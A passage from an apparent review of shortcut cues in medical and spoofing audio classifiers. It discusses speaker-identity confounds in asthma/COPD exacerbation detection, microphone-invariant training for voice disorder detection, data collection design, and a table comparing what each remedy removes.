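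Elabid and Arar mention two other methods designed to keep working on trimmed recordings. One, by Wang and colleagues, combines altered training recordings with meta-learning, which trains a model on several tasks so it adapts more easily to new ones. The other changes how the network weighs different parts of its representation. Wang and colleagues trimmed at 15 decibels, the strictest threshold that Elabid and Arar tried.

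### Converting every voice into one

In medical recordings, the speaker's identity can be the irrelevant cue. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (Yan, Simons and Urovi, 2026) uses recordings that patients with asthma or COPD made daily for three months with a phone app. The task was to recognise exacerbations, periods in which symptoms get worse. The full collection has 8,704 recordings from 56 people, including 804 recordings from exacerbations.

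Suppose one patient made 50 of 100 recordings during exacerbations and another made 5 of 100. A program that recognised the two voices and always ranked the first patient's recordings higher would have an AUC of

(50 × 95 + ½ × (50 × 50 + 5 × 95)) / (55 × 145) ≈ 0.78,

without having learned anything about how an exacerbation sounds. The artist effect in music works the same way.

Yan and colleagues tested for this by converting every recording into one target speaker's voice with FreeVC, which keeps the words and most of the melody of the speech. They trained one support vector machine on the original recordings and another on the converted ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a neural network with and without a method for suppressing speaker identity. The table gives the AUCs.

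| Task | Original voices | One converted voice | Neural network | Neural network, speaker suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable or exacerbated, same speakers in training and test | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Stable or exacerbated, different speakers | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Asthma or COPD exacerbation, different speakers | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Without conversion, the drop from 0.89 to 0.62 suggests that speakers shared between the training and test sets had inflated the first score. The comparison isn't exact, because the test with different speakers used a smaller dataset of 1,052 recordings by 21 people, only five of whom were in the test set.

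Yan and colleagues read the drops after conversion as evidence that the classifier had relied on the speakers' identity. This is plausible for the first row but not for the second, because the smaller set has equal numbers of stable and exacerbated recordings from each person. The speaker's identity, age or sex therefore could not help predict the label. The fall from 0.62 to 0.44 more likely means that conversion removed what little information about the illness the classifier was using, or that it added artefacts, which the researchers acknowledge is possible. FreeVC replaces hoarseness and unsteadiness in the voice, and exacerbations may affect both.

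The other method leaves the recordings alone. A shared network feeds two classifiers, one for the illness and one for the speaker. During training, the shared network changes so as to help the first and hinder the second, which amounts to minimising

(error on the illness) − λ × (error on the speaker),

where λ sets how strongly the network avoids information about the speaker. With different speakers in training and test, this left the AUC for exacerbations at 0.60. The researchers report that the recordings of each person clustered less tightly in the network's representation, so it had lost some information about identity without losing the illness. (They also report that a test of whether two recordings shared a speaker fell to 55% accuracy, which they call close to chance. With five equally frequent speakers, always answering "different" would be right about 80% of the time, so this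 figure is hard to interpret.)

The improvement from 0.65 to 0.73 in telling asthma from COPD is less certain because it depends on five test speakers who each had only one of the diseases. On an outside collection of 22 people, the method raised the AUC for the same distinction from 0.79 to 0.92. But the researchers describe balancing the two groups by number and not by age, and age alone predicted COPD fairly well in the Swedish collection.

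The study also shows how much the vocal cues to identity and illness overlap. The method made the network rely less on jitter, the small irregularities in the pitch of a voice, when separating stable from exacerbated speech, but more on jitter when separating asthma from COPD.

### Making a model ignore the microphone

Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, simulated 20 smartphones by applying each phone's measured frequency response to recordings from the Saarbrücken Voice Dataset. In that dataset, healthy people and people with voice disorders all spoke into a headset microphone under controlled conditions. A classifier based on wav2vec 2.0 had a mean recall of 84.0% on the original recordings and an average of 81.3% across the simulated phones. Mean recall was lowest, at 71.5%, on the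 simulated Moto G9, which weakens sound between 0.5 and 2 kHz.

Their remedy trains the network on pairs, each made of a recording and a phone version of it. An extra part of the network turns each version into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers compute the correlation C between every number in the first list and every number in the second, over a batch of recordings, and add a penalty to the usual training error:

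Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.005 × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first term is smallest when each number varies in the same way with or without the phone. The second term penalizes different numbers for carrying the same information, which prevents the network from minimizing the first term with a representation too simple to be useful.

In one experiment, the system was trained on ten of the 20 simulated phones, and every Motorola phone was kept for the test. Mean recall on the unfamiliar Moto G9 rose from 71.5% to 78.6%, while recall on the headset recordings stayed at about 84%. The gap between the Moto G9 and the headset shrank from 12.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

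The method closed up to 62% of the average gap on phones that were not in the training data. Adding phone versions to the training data worked about as well on familiar phones but improved results only about half as much on unfamiliar ones. A method like Yan's, which hinders a second classifier, also closed less of the gap on unfamiliar phones.

When the researchers included the Moto G9 in training, the average gain over all phones was usually slightly smaller. A network trained to give the same answer with and without the 0.5 to 2 kHz band may learn to ignore that band, although it probably contains useful information about the voice.

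As with the coughs from Zambia, the losses come from unfamiliar equipment. They are not evidence of a shortcut, because everyone used the same headset. It is unclear whether the method would help with a collection such as TORGO, where recording conditions differ between the groups, because applying a simulated phone to both groups would leave most of that difference in place. A frequency response also doesn't include background noise, room acoustics or a phone's automatic volume control.

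### Changing how the data are collected

Recording patients and controls with the same equipment in the same room prevents the recording conditions from predicting the diagnosis, including conditions that nobody thought to check. This can't be done for old collections, and it narrows what the model learns, as the Moto G9 result shows for the Saarbrücken data. Recording both groups with the same mixture of phones and rooms would keep the variety without letting the conditions predict the diagnosis. Developers would still have to check that this had worked, as the scores on the non-speech parts of Neurovoz showed.

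Equal recording conditions also don't remove differences between people, such as age, which require matching. Yan's smaller set avoids these differences by comparing recordings of the same patient on better and worse days. This controls for age, sex, accent and (if people keep the same phone) equipment, but it reduced the data from 8,704 recordings to 1,052. It also works only for conditions that come and go, so it would be little help in diagnosing dementia.

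Using only transcripts, as recommended in research on ADReSSo, removes the effects of the room, the microphone and the sound of the voice. This is reasonable for dementia, which affects word choice, but bad for voice disorders, where the evidence is in the sound. Transcripts can also contain cues of their own, such as the interviewer's questions in the depression interviews. If software writes the transcripts, noisy recordings may produce more errors, which would again give the system information about the room.

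### What each remedy takes away

A drop in the ordinary score after a remedy can mean that the system lost the cue, real information or both. A better comparison tests systems with and without the remedy on data where the cue can't help. If the system with the remedy does worse there, the remedy has probably removed real information. The table shows this comparison for the experiments above. Higher figures are better in every row except the second.

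| Remedy | Test in which the cue can't help | Without remedy | With remedy | What else it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting points (Klemt and colleagues, second version) | Videos with silence trimmed, AUC | 79.5% | 93.7% | Real evidence found only at the start |
| Training on trimmed audio (Elabid and Arar, layer 6) | Trimmed ASVspoof 2019 recordings, EER | 10.2% | 5.3% | Breaths and quiet speech, if the threshold is strict |
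| Training on real videos only (Smeu and colleagues) | Videos with silence trimmed, AUC | 83.1% | 83.5% | Any evidence besides a mismatch of sound and lips |
| Microphone penalty (Ewert and colleagues) | Simulated Moto G9, not in training, mean recall | 71.5% | 78.6% | Frequencies that some phones weaken |
| Conversion to one voice (Yan and colleagues) | New speakers, balanced for each person, AUC | 0.62 | 0.44 | Hoarseness and other signs of illness in the voice |
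| Suppressing speaker identity (Yan and colleagues) | The same, AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | Signs of illness that also identify a person |

Trimming and random starting points remove the least information, because they target one known cue at a known place. The artist filter, matching and filtering out sound below 20 Hz also remove little, though matching on symptoms removes some signs of the illness too, as it did for COVID-19. Voice conversion removes a whole class of properties, apparently including signs of the illness. The genre correction for SongEval removes too little, since it leaves the biased ratings in place.

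The comparison probably favours the remedies somewhat. A system trained on whole recordings loses points on trimmed ones partly because they are unfamiliar, so the cue may not explain all of its deficit in the first two rows. The comparison also requires a test that neutralises the cue, which a researcher can build only after identifying it. For undiscovered cues, the options are training only on real recordings and collecting the data under equal conditions, but this kind of test can't show how well either worked.
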